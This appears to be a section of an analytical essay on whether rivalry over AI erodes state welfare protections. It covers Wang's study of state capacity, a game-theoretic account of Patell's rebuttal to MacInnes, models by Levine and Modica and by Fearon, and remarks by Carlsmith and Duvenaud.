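Some evidence exists on how rivalry over AI affects states. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, using leaders' statements since 2017, national AI strategies and the institutions governments set up to carry out those strategies. Wang graded each country on four kinds of state capacity. Coercive capacity is the ability to direct industry and society by means other than the market. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise money, data and other resources. Delivery capacity is the ability to coordinate and to provide public goods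 such as research networks and AI education. Informational capacity is the ability to collect and analyze data for policy.

Wang found that the more sharply a country's leaders perceived foreign competition, the more they invested in these capacities. The United States, which has officially called China a strategic competitor since 2017, received the highest grades. For example, it restricted exports of advanced chips, which Wang treats as a marked departure from market principles. Brazil, which has no serious rival in its region, was rated moderate on everything except informational capacity, and its plan is worth about $4 billion.

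Singapore has a far smaller population than Brazil, but Wang graded it strong on all four capacities and put its funding target at about $10 billion. Its leaders have presented AI as a matter of national survival for an island without natural resources. A country's size therefore can't explain all of the pattern, though wealth and Singapore's long history of digital government may explain part of it.

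Wang also argues that once leaders agree that AI is important, they often build it up in a "state of exception", outside ordinary institutional routines. This part of the study comes closest to MacInnes's concern, because those routines include many of the checks that protect citizens.

The study has serious limits as a test of the thesis. Wang deliberately chose four countries that had all strengthened their states, which helps in looking for a shared cause but leaves out any country that faced the rivalry and did not strengthen its state. The study also leaves out China, the rival that worries American leaders most. The evidence is mostly official documents, and governments announce more than they carry out. Some of the grading is generous. Wang counts the $500 billion Stargate project as American extractive capacity, though private companies such as OpenAI and SoftBank run it. Wang also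 concedes that direct extraction from American society is still limited.

Wang measured the strength of states, not the welfare of their people. Much of what the four governments built, such as training programmes and research institutes, was harmless or useful to their citizens. France founded a national institute to evaluate AI models and strengthened its data protection authority, and Brazil set up a centre for algorithmic transparency. At least on paper, these reforms protect citizens better than before.

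## Whether a good order can survive competition: Patell's rebuttal and other responses

Liam Patell spoke directly after MacInnes, giving a six-minute talk on "Evolutionary Game Theory and the Structure of States". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Patell argued that equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematics of how strategies spread or die out according to how well they do against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that the evolution may be cultural, so the theory can cover institutions that governments copy from one another. In the earlier example of two types of state, each type had a fixed strength, but in evolutionary game theory a type's success can depend on what its rivals do. For example,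 harsh states may do well among trusting neighbours but badly among ones that retaliate.

Patell's model is not available in written form. The institute gives the model's conclusion but not the payoffs or strategies behind it, and Patell's GovAI staff profile lists no publications. A paper whose title fits the talk, "Cooperation as Bulwark", is still in progress. The title suggests that cooperation between states provides the protection, and a standard game shows how it could.

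### A game between two states

This game is an illustration, not Patell's model. In each round, two governments each decide whether to protect their people's welfare or cut it to gain strength. The numbers measure how well each state does in its own government's judgment.

| | B protects | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | 3 for A, 3 for B | 1 for A, 4 for B |
| A cuts | 4 for A, 1 for B | 2 for A, 2 for B |

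This game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the governments play it only once, each does better by cutting, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

Suppose the game goes on indefinitely, and each government protects welfare until the other cuts it, then cuts in every later round. Let w be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. At w = 0.5, a payoff of 2 next round is worth 1 this round. Protecting for ever brings 3 each round, which is worth 3/(1 − w). Cutting now brings 4 this round and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Protection is at least as good when w is 0.5 or more. If the first cut yields 10 instead of 4, w must be at least 0.875.

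So two selfish rivals can sustain a decent order with no authority above them. The punishment is odd, though, because a government answers its rival's harshness by treating its own people worse. The threat is believable, since a state facing a harsh rival gets 2 by cutting welfare and only 1 by maintaining it. But if either state tests the threat, people in both countries suffer. Trade sanctions would be a kinder punishment if they hurt the offender enough.

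Real states do seem to reciprocate. Bowling (2017), in *International Cooperation*, tested several strategies from the theory against relations between states. Tit-for-tat, which repeats whatever the other side did last, held up well, and so did cooperating with states that have a reputation for cooperating. This evidence concerns how states treat each other, and they may respond differently to how a rival treats its own population.

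### How the arrangement can fail

Small changes to the game make protection much harder to sustain.

| Change to the game | Smallest weight on the next round at which protection holds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| A government notices a cut in only one round out of four | 0.8 |
| Each government subtracts half its rival's payoff from its own | 0.8 |
| The first cut has a one-in-four chance of winning a permanent lead | 0.67 |
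| The first cut has a one-in-two chance of winning a permanent lead | No weight below 1 is enough |

Hidden cuts weaken the threat of retaliation. If a government notices a cut with probability q in each round, and can't infer it from its own losses, the threshold is 1/(1 + q). During the Cold War, the United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Institutions are also only partly visible. Foreign diplomats can read a new conscription law but may never learn how many people the secret police are holding.

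AI might help with this. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge suggests that AIs may find it hard to deceive each other because others can read their internal states directly. But for this to work between two rival states, each would have to let the other inspect the systems that run its government, and few governments would agree.

The second change accounts for relative strength, since a state that wants to win territory cares less about its own strength than about its lead over its rival. If each government subtracts a fraction r of its rival's payoff from its own, the threshold becomes (1 + 2r)/(2 + r). At r = 1, only the gap between the two states counts, so mutual protection is worth no more than mutual cutting, and no government that discounts the future at all will keep to mutual protection.

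This is a problem for a reply that assumes two states. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but matters less when there are more. In the game, likewise, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.75 if three states play in pairs and each subtracts half of the others' average payoff. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, replied that such analyses depend on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions, so political scientists have not settled whether relative gains matter more or less as the number of states grows.

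Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. States that grow stronger by treating people well would not face one. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that freedom and private property have been the most effective way to achieve growth, and that this has kept Western governments aligned with their citizens' interests. He expects that to change once states no longer need their people. If he is right, AGI would create the dilemma that an equilibrium like Patell's would then have to solve.

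A permanent lead does the most damage, because a rival can retaliate only if there is a later round. Suppose the first cut has a chance h of putting the rival out of the contest, after which the winner gets 4 in every round. The threshold is then 1/(2 − 2h), and if h is 0.5 or more, even a very patient government will cut. A state might think AGI offers such a chance if a short lead in AI research could grow into a lasting military one.

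In a limiting case of Levine and Modica's model of conflict, a society that has lost all its land can never get any back, so one of two societies always ends up with everything. If the starting division of land is random, the weaker society is as likely to win as the stronger. An irreversible lead therefore removes the protection that retaliation gives and makes the outcome depend more on luck and less on institutions.

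Even if neither can land a knockout blow, two states may be able to restrain themselves only partly. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can limit their military competition only as far as a "war constraint" allows, since a state that disarms too far invites attack. Because arms cost money, a state that arms to deter its rival values the existing peace less. War then becomes more tempting to that state, so its rival needs more arms too. The model doesn't include people's welfare, but it implies that even two states that succeed in cooperating will use some resources for weapons instead of for their people.

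The technology of war also matters. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends Fearon's model and argues that making attack easier can sometimes lead to better outcomes. Knowing that there are only two states is therefore not enough to predict how well their people will live.

### More than two states

With three or more states, it is harder to retaliate against only the offender. A government can put a tariff on one country's goods, but its domestic institutions are the same for all its neighbours. Suppose A cuts welfare and B retaliates by cutting its own. C, which has no quarrel with B, now faces two neighbours that have cut welfare. Unless C knows that B was only retaliating, it may cut welfare too, so one offence can end the arrangement everywhere.

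On the other hand, additional states can form a coalition, whereas in a world of two states the weaker one has no potential allies. Millidge stresses that being more powerful than any other agent is very different from being more powerful than all of them together. If one state gains too much by mistreating its people, the others can join forces against it.

In *Survival of the Weakest*, Levine and Modica (2022) present a model in which outside powers protect better institutions. Two societies compete for land, and each has a commercial elite and a military elite. The commercial elite is stronger under "inclusive" institutions, and the military elite is stronger under "extractive" ones, which transfer more from merchants to soldiers. Levine and Modica assume that an extractive society is more likely to win a direct contest, but a balance of power between two inclusive societies can still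 last.

This requires two conditions. The first is strong outsiders, who tend to break up any state that comes to dominate, as in Levine and Modica's earlier model. The second is a military technology that makes defence demanding. When a wall is enough to keep an enemy out, military elites have more to gain from imposing extractive rule. Once cannon made walls unreliable, defence took much more effort. This strengthened commercial elites' incentive to fight for inclusive institutions relative to military elites' incentive to fight for extractive ones.

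Levine and Modica use this to explain why Europe had competing inclusive states, while China, where the Mongol conquests had weakened the outsiders, had extractive empires. India had strong outsiders but got modern military technology late, and its competing states remained extractive. The history is contestable, but the model provides an answer to MacInnes on one important point, because it includes a military technology that gave the better institutions an advantage even though the worse ones still won most direct contests.

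Nobody in this model retaliates to enforce a promise. The elites consider only the current period, so the result, unlike that of the two-state game, doesn't depend on patience. It does depend on outsiders, and there would be none if two states divided the whole world between them. Levine and Modica also leave out peasants as political actors, because peasants never held power for long before the Industrial Revolution. A society that is inclusive by the model's definition could therefore still treat most of its inhabitants badly.

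### Getting to a good equilibrium

The two-state game has a second equilibrium, in which both governments always cut. If a government expects its rival to cut whatever happens, it can only lose by protecting. Levine and Modica began their earlier paper with this problem. The possibility of future rewards and punishments allows many equilibria, and a theory that only shows they exist doesn't predict which one a society will reach.

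Suppose many states play the game in random pairs. Some always cut, and the others protect until their rival cuts. The strategy that earns more becomes more common. If the weight on the next round is 0.9, protectors spread once they make up more than a ninth of all states. If the weight is 0.6, they spread only above two thirds. A region that starts below the tipping point moves towards universal cutting, even though universal protection would also be stable once reached.

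The starting point matters especially for a world of two states, which would probably come about after all the others had been defeated or absorbed. If MacInnes is right about what competition favours, the last two states could be among the harshest, and they would begin their rivalry in the bad equilibrium. A good order would be easier to establish while states with decent institutions are still common.

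Governments could also try to negotiate an end to the competition. But in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that states must agree on a particular deal before they can enforce it, and that there are always many possible deals. A government that cares about the future has more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will last. Two states might both want to protect welfare and still spend years arguing over how much each must give up.

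### Does the reply refute MacInnes?

MacInnes concluded that welfare can fall "under sufficiently competitive conditions", and Patell concluded that it can survive under some competitive conditions. These conclusions are compatible, and would conflict only if MacInnes had claimed that rivalry between states always erodes welfare. Neither written account of the talk records such a claim, or a reply from MacInnes to Patell.

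The reply still weakens a careless version of the argument, which moves from "competition selects institutions" to "competition selects harsh institutions" and then treats anarchy itself as the cause. If an equilibrium like Patell's exists, anarchy alone is not enough to erode welfare. Anyone who predicts such erosion must also show that retaliation would fail, perhaps because welfare cuts are hard to detect or because one side could gain a permanent lead.

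Schaeffer's doubt about whether the talk was platitudinous or wrong matches the gap Patell's reply exposed between a weak and a strong reading of selection. If selection means only that some institutions last longer than others, the premise is close to a platitude, but if it means that the harshest always win, a stable equilibrium that preserves welfare is a counterexample. The thesis is worth discussing only if it claims something between these two, and then it depends on the particular technology and on how states respond to each other.

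### Carlsmith's two kinds of loss

Joe Carlsmith's keynote, "Can Goodness Compete?", addressed the same question but was not a response to MacInnes. Carlsmith distinguished two ways good values might lose, and the distinction shows what an equilibrium like Patell's could and couldn't fix.

In a negative-sum dynamic, competition leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative would. Arms races are the usual example. Both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to coordinate. Schaeffer noted that Carlsmith left open how likely such coordination is to succeed. In a longer version of the talk given the same month, Carlsmith was optimistic about avoiding many of these losses. The two-state game is also a negative-sum dynamic, because both governments prefer 3 to 2.

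The other possibility is that good values are a handicap in themselves. Some writers on AI assume that an agent with good values can copy whatever strategy its worst rival uses and differ only in what it does with the resources it gains. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption and thinks it may well be false. As an extreme case, he imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would spread more slowly, and they couldn't bargain with the locust because it wants the waste itself.

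More ordinary handicaps are closer to MacInnes's subject. A government may refuse to torture or lie, or may have to defend fragile human bodies that its rival is willing to abandon. Carlsmith also warned against taking comfort from the success of liberal democracies, since a century or so covers only a small sample of possible political systems.

Suppose instead that the ruler of A doesn't care about welfare and likes a frightened population, so that mutual cutting is worth 3.5 to that ruler rather than 2. Mutual protection is worth only 3, so retaliation now leaves the ruler better off, and no amount of patience will make the threat work. Two governments reluctant to erode welfare face a coordination problem, but a protective state facing a ruler like this one must be strong enough to defend itself or find some way to restrict the competition.

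Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some restriction of competition, but he worries about what that would involve. Restricting competition between states could mean creating an authority able to stop any government from gaining power by mistreating its people. An authority that strong might itself become a tyranny, leaving its subjects no rival state to flee to.

### Duvenaud's verdict

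Duvenaud agreed with MacInnes's method of looking for historical parallels more than with anyone's solution. He told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that the main forces shaping the future are "not a total mystery", but that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. He made no exception for Patell's equilibrium, and an equilibrium is in any case an end state rather than a path to one.

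The best plan he could see was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. MacInnes's argument applies directly to property rights, because property law is an institution like any other. After AGI, a state that lets millions of idle owners keep their land and shares gives up resources that a less scrupulous rival would seize and spend on its own strength. Whether the owners keep their property would then depend on whether the state can bear that loss, or whether its rivals also have some reason to honour such claims.
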